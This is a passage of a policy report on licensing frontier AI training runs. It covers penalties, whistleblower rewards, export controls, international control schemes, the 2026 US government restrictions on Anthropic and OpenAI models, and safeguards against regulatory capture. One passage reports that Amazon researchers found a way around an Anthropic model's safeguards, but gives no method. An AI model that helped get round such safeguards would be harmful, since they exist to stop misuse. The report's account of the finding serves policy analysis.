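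Governments can act quickly when they have the power. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a Commerce Department order, issued late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, that told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. That order covered access to finished models, but an order telling a cloud company to stop a training run could be just as fast. Cloud contracts should allow for such orders, so that the provider can obey without fear that its customer will sue.

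Losing suppliers can cripple a company. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred US firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE announced within a month that its main operations had stopped. President Trump intervened, and ZTE regained its suppliers in July after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine. Losing access to new chips would hurt an AI lab more slowly, because it could keep training on the ones it had. The ZTE case also suggests that a very severe penalty may not last, because the harm it does creates pressure to reverse it.

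For the same reason, the authority should avoid shutting down the applicant's whole business. Stopping all its sales for 20 days would cost it about $2.7 billion, as much as the fine, but would also cut off hospitals and companies that had done nothing wrong. Cutting power only to the training halls would be easier to defend.

Banning the resulting model is the most closely targeted remedy. If the authority discovered an illegal run before the model earned anything, a ban would cost the applicant the $0.82 billion gain and the $1.4 billion it had spent on computing. With a 30% chance of detection, an additional fine of about $0.5 billion would be enough to deter the applicant. Like an order under the FRONTIER Act, the ban should also cover modified and distilled copies.

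Shareholders pay a company's fine, so the executives who chose to cheat may lose little. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. The authority could require a lab's chief executive and head of computing to certify its list of clusters and training runs in the same way. The penalty should apply only to deliberate falsehoods, because executives who feared prison for honest mistakes would tell inspectors as little as possible.

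None of this would reliably deter someone who believed the lab must win. To stop that person, the authority has to cut off the chips or the power.

### Rewarding and protecting people who report

A large illegal run needs many people, and any of them could report it. Suppose ten people know about an undeclared run at the applicant and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 40%. Raising each person's chance to 15% would raise the combined chance to 80% and cut the necessary fine from about $2 billion to $1 billion. The ten would probably influence one another, so the real improvement could be smaller.

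The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On a $2.7 billion fine, the reward would be between $270 million and $810 million. The SEC has paid an award near the low end of that range, $279 million to one person in 2023. Large rewards make sense at AI labs because a senior researcher may own shares worth tens of millions of dollars, and reporting the lab could destroy much of their value. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long to report. A gate should copy this rule, or an employee might let the run grow in the hope of a bigger fine.

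A whistleblower who expects to lose a career needs legal protection as well as money. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety incidents. The first person to notice a hidden cluster might be a technician, an accountant or an employee of the cloud company. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal acts, but a national gate would need equivalent protection in every state, including for contractors. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals is a reason to state exactly which disclosures are lawful.

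Companies could also have a reason to report. The US Justice Department gives immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member that confesses. A cloud provider that had helped with an illegal training run could receive the same offer if it preserved the evidence and cut off the lab's access to its chips. The lab would then have to worry that its own supplier would report it first.

### Moving the run abroad

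The applicant could not easily ship its cluster to another country. The 320,000 H100s cost about $8 billion, and the new site would need about 350 megawatts of power. Renting a foreign cluster and sending over the checkpoint would be more practical.

US export controls offer some leverage over that cluster. They cover many chips made abroad, because chip makers depend on American technology. The United States could license exports only to data centres that agree to honour the authority's refusals, and stop supplying any that break the agreement. This leverage weakens once the chips arrive, unless they need regularly renewed licences to keep working.

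The November 2026 export rule provides part of the legal design. According to Morrison Foerster, its limits on remote access depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as well as where the chips are. A similar rule could deny chips to any data centre that served a developer the authority had refused. But the current rule's exemption for US-headquartered buyers might let the applicant send chips to its own Malaysian subsidiary without a licence.

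The checkpoint needs an export control too. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced that May that it was withdrawing the rule, before companies had to comply. A gate could include a similar licence requirement for any checkpoint that is awaiting a decision or that the authority has refused. Moving one abroad without a licence would then be an offence, although the rule would not physically stop someone from carrying it out of the country on a drive.

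Barnett warns that researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. A similar rule could forbid them to work abroad on a training run that the authority had refused, though it would not cover foreign researchers who left the country.

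The threat of losing customers may be stronger than any of these controls. If half of the applicant's revenue came from the United States, a 60-day ban on sales there would cost it about $4.1 billion, five times the value of its lead. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell models in Europe. A sales ban would have little effect on a lab that wanted the model for its own research, and almost none on a lab backed by a government that did not need American customers.

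### Two designs for an international system

A foreign lab that never depended on the United States could ignore these measures. Proposals for international control are meant to bring such labs under the same rules.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would begin with the United States and China, which would govern it through an Executive Council. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to get the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

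To enforce the limits, members would first use intelligence, purchase records and challenge inspections to find existing chips. They would then move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access until secure monitoring hardware was ready. They would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods. If a country broke the rules or did not join, members could respond with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and then with stronger measures to disrupt its AI development.

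Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up America's technological lead, forgoing useful AI and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They also say that political support does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

A further weakness is that a member could break out quickly, because the agreement would leave most chips running existing models. A country that expelled the inspectors and kept two million H100-equivalents, roughly China's present capacity, could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilisation, when sanctions would barely have begun. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and note that destroying the chips and factories might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they think keeping the chips would be more politically acceptable.

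Belfield would let national regulators decide on individual runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safeguards, check whether each country enforced them, and help members share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid exports of the most advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. Belfield argues that chips suit this approach better than nuclear materials do. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

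| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10^24 FLOP | No advanced chips for countries without certified rules |
| Who approves a run | The coalition, within a narrow band | Each country's regulator |
| First members | The United States and China | Countries in the existing network of AI safety institutes |
| Main incentive to join | Avoiding catastrophe and sanctions | Access to chips |

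Belfield's design requires less of governments and could develop from existing institutions, though he expects this to take years or decades. Its incentive works only while countries need imported chips. A member could also import chips for several years and then leave with them. North Korea similarly joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

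China's need for American chips is already uncertain. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Chinese labs have responded to the shortage by getting more from each chip. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind. If so, export controls still give the United States leverage, but it should not count on keeping it indefinitely.

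### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, though not about permission to train. President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold them during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

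Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The United States and China did commit to holding a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and opening a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

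Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This position rules out, for now, any body like the ones Belfield or Scher and colleagues propose.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement would not limit which models a country could train. AsiaOne reports that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

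The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. As a modest first step, each country could notify the other of very large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Neither side gained a veto, but each had less reason to mistake a test for an attack. Notices of training runs would be harder to check, because a missile launch is visible from space and a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

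### Would a gate hand the lead to China?

Critics of a gate argue that slowing American labs would let China overtake them. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China in innovation rather than burden developers with European-style regulation, and shows that some Democrats also fear falling behind. The Center for American Progress quotes Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, accept part of this argument. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

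Supporters reply that China's progress depends partly on America's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that if US labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as a fast follower that hopes to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay within one or two years of the United States instead of falling four or five behind. On this view, better security and export enforcement would affect the lead much more than a short review of each large run. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in both policies, argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

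A simple calculation shows how much depends on these claims. If American progress stopped completely, the time a rival needed to catch up would be

T = L / s

The rival catches up in L/s months, where L is the lead, measured in months of the rival's present progress, and s is the rival's new speed as a share of its present speed. With a six-month lead and no change in speed, the rival catches up in six months. If it progresses only half as fast without American models to copy, it takes a year. With an 18-month lead and the same halved speed, it takes three years. Nobody has measured s, and it could be close to one if Chinese labs now make most of their own improvements.

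An ordinary review would use up much less of the lead than a complete halt. If the applicant files early, the main direct delay to its pretraining is the ten-day stop after day 69. The waiting period after training is a greater burden, because it slows research. But even 90 days is half of a six-month lead, and the authority would need to consider how delays to several generations of models would add up.

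The disagreement also depends on the kind of danger. If the authority refuses a model because criminals or a foreign army could misuse it, then letting China build it first may be worse than letting the applicant continue. If it refuses because nobody knows how to control the model, then building it first would only bring the accident forward, without protecting the United States. The authority should therefore state which danger it fears, and the government should judge the foreign competition separately.

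The objection is weak against short reviews but much stronger against a long refusal by one country. Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint requires international verification, and Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad as early as possible. A domestic refusal can provide time to negotiate and improve safety methods. Once a foreign lab is close to training an equally dangerous model, the authority will need either an agreement that covers that lab or a better reason to keep refusing than the hope that no such model will exist.

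## Keeping the authority independent and bound by rules

An authority strong enough to stop a $1.4 billion training run could also misuse that power. Officials might refuse a run to punish a company that had annoyed the president, or approve one because they relied on the lab for advice and future jobs. The closest thing to a real test came in the summer of 2026, when the US government restricted who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs could still train models, but controls on training would face the same problems.

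### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, but the disclaimer applied only to one section, and the order left the agencies' existing powers intact.

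The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

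The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but never with such a broad effect on an AI model. The head of the department's export bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The Export Control Reform Act exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on court review. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims, but not the ordinary claim that the department had acted arbitrarily.

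The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and that Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic disputes how dangerous the technique was, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

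Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

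The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a product when it has legal leverage over the company. Officials may have had secret evidence that justified the order, but if Anthropic's tests are accurate, the same standard would also have stopped OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market. Outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified without seeing the standard. An 18-day halt to training would cost the applicant about $275 million in idle chip time, so it would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

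### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step but objected, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), to making it "the long-term default".

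The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and on 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a full launch on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

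The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government took a rival's models off the market. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls implicitly threatened every other lab. Informal pressure can be harder to challenge than a formal refusal, because OpenAI had no order to take to court and no written reasons to dispute.

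The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion, according to people who described it to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Several officials would take part in each review, so it is unclear who would be responsible for a bad decision. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public does not know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the models.

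Secrecy also made the framework less useful. Some in the industry feared that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. The government still had not released it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covered.

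### Could outsiders tell safety from favour?

Critics with different politics object to these powers. The Center for American Progress, which leans left, says that under secret rules the president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and the center accepts that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate". It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override.

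In a libertarian piece for the Cato Institute, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and therefore threatens constitutionally protected speech. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that Trump's order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Both criticisms would apply to a gate whose law simply told officials to refuse "dangerous" runs.

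Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company since February. The later restriction on OpenAI is evidence against this, since it suggests a wider worry about hacking. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its own. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether the difference reflected the risk, the timing or the government's view of each company.

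The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did reach the courts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

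The California decision shows that a court can recognise retaliation even when officials cite national security, but the appeals court's decision shows that a company may still lose under another statute. The appeals court majority's reasoning could apply to any lab that updates its own models. A gating law should therefore forbid the authority to consider a lab's political statements, its lawsuits or its terms for government contracts. It should also limit officials' ability to get around that rule by using other laws, such as export controls.

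### When the labs control the regulator

The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because an authority that lacks enough experts or computers may borrow them from those companies. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, provide computing for government tests and contribute evaluations that officials could use across the industry. OpenAI sent experts to Washington during the tests of GPT-5.6. Such help may be necessary for now, but a lab that helps write the common tests could make them easier for itself than for its rivals.

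Companies can also influence the rules. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes the June order as friendlier to industry than leaked drafts suggested, and Pillsbury cites reports that officials edited it in response to industry concerns. Agencies should listen to companies that know more than they do. But in ordinary federal rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft and the comments it receives, so others can see who asked for what.

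The August framework excludes open models, even though nobody can take back weights once they are published. Nvidia's staff took part in the August briefings, and Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met the president the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This doesn't show that Nvidia obtained the exclusion, but published comments would have helped outsiders judge whether it came from lobbying or from a technical argument.

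Rules can also protect large companies from smaller ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big firms that have read the framework. David Sacks made a broader charge, calling Amodei's November plan for frontier regulation "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same article reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support is as consistent with believing the danger is real as with wanting regulation to protect their labs from competition.

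Asking who would pay is a better test of Sacks's charge. Amodei's plan would spare companies far from the frontier, which counts against the charge. But a fixed cost can hurt smaller firms. The inspection team proposed for the applicant would cost $6 million a year, less than half a percent of the cost of the applicant's training run. A company training at 10^25 FLOP would spend about $14 million on computing, so the same team would add more than 40% to that cost. Sacks would have a strong case against a gate that imposed the same review on both companies.

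Labs may also choose lenient evaluators. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and these factories cut their pollution.

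The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that random assignment alone would be enough. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a frontier model, and a second AI evaluator may disagree with the first in good faith. But the auditors' incentives were very similar to those of an evaluator who hopes a lab will invite them back.

### Four possible institutions

The choice of institution determines who can put pressure on the authority.

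| Institution | Who chooses the decision-makers | Who pays | How it could lose its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency, such as the Commerce Department | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers | The president orders a decision |
| Independent commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president and Senate, for fixed terms | Mostly the regulated companies, through fees | The president dismisses members or leaves seats empty |
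| Industry-funded body, such as FINRA | Its board, on which the industry has seats | The regulated companies | The largest companies resist strict rules or budgets |
| Private auditors assigned by the government | The audit firms, but the government matches them to labs | The labs, through a common fund | Auditors hope for other work from the labs |

An ordinary agency can act fastest, as the Commerce Department showed, but one politician can direct it. A commission spreads the decision among several members, usually from both parties, so a president has more people to persuade. The legal protections against removing those members are not fully reliable. By law, a president may remove a nuclear commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and Hanson said it was without cause. That year the Supreme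 Court also let the president keep dismissed members of other commissions out of office while their cases continued.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and instead rely on existing regulators and industry standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

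FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is the usual model for an industry body. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Their fees fund it, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. A similar body for AI could pay engineers much more than the government does. The nearest equivalent so far is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and several leading AI companies released. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation, but the commitment is voluntary, so it lacks the compulsory membership that is FINRA's main source of power.

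The model is also a poor fit for AI. FINRA can anger any one of its more than 3,000 member firms without endangering its funding, but a body funded by five frontier labs could not. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If a private body refused the applicant's run, its refusal might likewise have to wait for government review.

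Assigned auditors would be better suited to gathering evidence than to making the final decision, because they have no public mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. There are also too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that third-party audits depend on a system of certified assessors that does not yet exist and would take years to build.

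The most promising arrangement is a commission that decides whether to stop a training run and assigns auditors to the labs. The labs would pay for the commission and the auditors but have no say in choosing them. In an emergency, the chair could halt a run alone, but the other members would have to vote within a few days to keep it stopped. If Congress will not create a commission, it could apply the same rules to an existing agency, though the president could interfere with that agency more easily.

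### Rules for the gate

The authority should publish which dangers can justify a refusal, how much risk it will accept and what kinds of evidence it needs. It can keep the test questions secret so that labs do not train models to answer them. If part of a standard must stay classified, the authority could give a court a dated hash of the document before a review begins, so that a judge could later confirm that officials had not changed the standard for one company.

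Deadlines matter because a hostile official can do as much harm by ignoring an application as by refusing it. The authority should keep to the applicant's timetable, publish how long each lab waits, and report every missed deadline to Congress, naming the official responsible.

The authority should give written reasons for any refusal. Even in a national security case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms, and to respond to it. The authority should also check whether similar models from other labs have the same problem. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, that check would have shown within days that Fable was not unusual.

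Congress would have to provide the lab's appeal by statute, because Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The court should have to rule within a fixed period, such as 20 days. Idle chips would cost the lab about $300 million over those 20 days, and the court should be able to order the authority to pay that cost if officials acted in bad faith. The judges and some of the lab's lawyers would need security clearances, or the government could win by calling its evidence secret.

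Emergency orders should expire unless the commission renews them with new reasons. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would cost the applicant up to $690 million. A 14-day order would cost about $215 million and should be long enough to test a single suspected danger. An expiry date is also more reliable than the congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

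The authority also needs options short of a complete halt. Rasser (2026) argues for such options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, written after the June shutdown. At a gate on training, the authority could lock the checkpoint but let the lab use the chips to serve customers, or it could let training continue but restrict who may use the model inside the lab.

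Funding should not depend on how many runs the authority approves, or each refusal would reduce its budget. An annual fee on registered chips would avoid this. At $25 per H100-equivalent, the applicant would pay $15.5 million a year for its 620,000 chips, while a company with 3,200 would pay $80,000. Congress should let the authority spend the fees without a new vote every year, though it could still cut the funding later. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't need an annual vote for its funding either, but Congress cut its funding limit by nearly half in 2025.

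Commissioners and reviewers should not own shares in AI labs, chip makers or cloud companies, and should wait after leaving office before taking jobs there. To recruit good people on those terms, the authority would have to pay well above the ordinary federal scale, which ends near $200,000. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not cover the president, so the gating law should keep the White House out of individual cases. Any contact between the White House and the authority about a pending application should go into a log that the lab and the court can read.

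Finally, outsiders should test the gate. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, invented a company with little more than a postal address and obtained a licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. They then altered the licence so that they could buy much more material than the original allowed. The GAO could send the gating authority an application that conceals a computing cluster or lacks a test result, and see whether anyone notices.

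Testing for favouritism is harder because there will be few decisions to compare. Suppose the authority completes 20 full reviews and refuses six of the runs, including three of the five from one lab. That lab's refusal rate is 60%, compared with 20% for the other labs. But if the authority had picked the six at random, there would still be about a 13% chance of refusing at least three of that lab's runs. The GAO should therefore also give old applications to a second panel, with the company's name and other identifying details removed. If the second panel regularly approved runs that the authority had refused, and most of those runs came from the same lab, Congress would have much better evidence of bias than the refusal rates alone provide.
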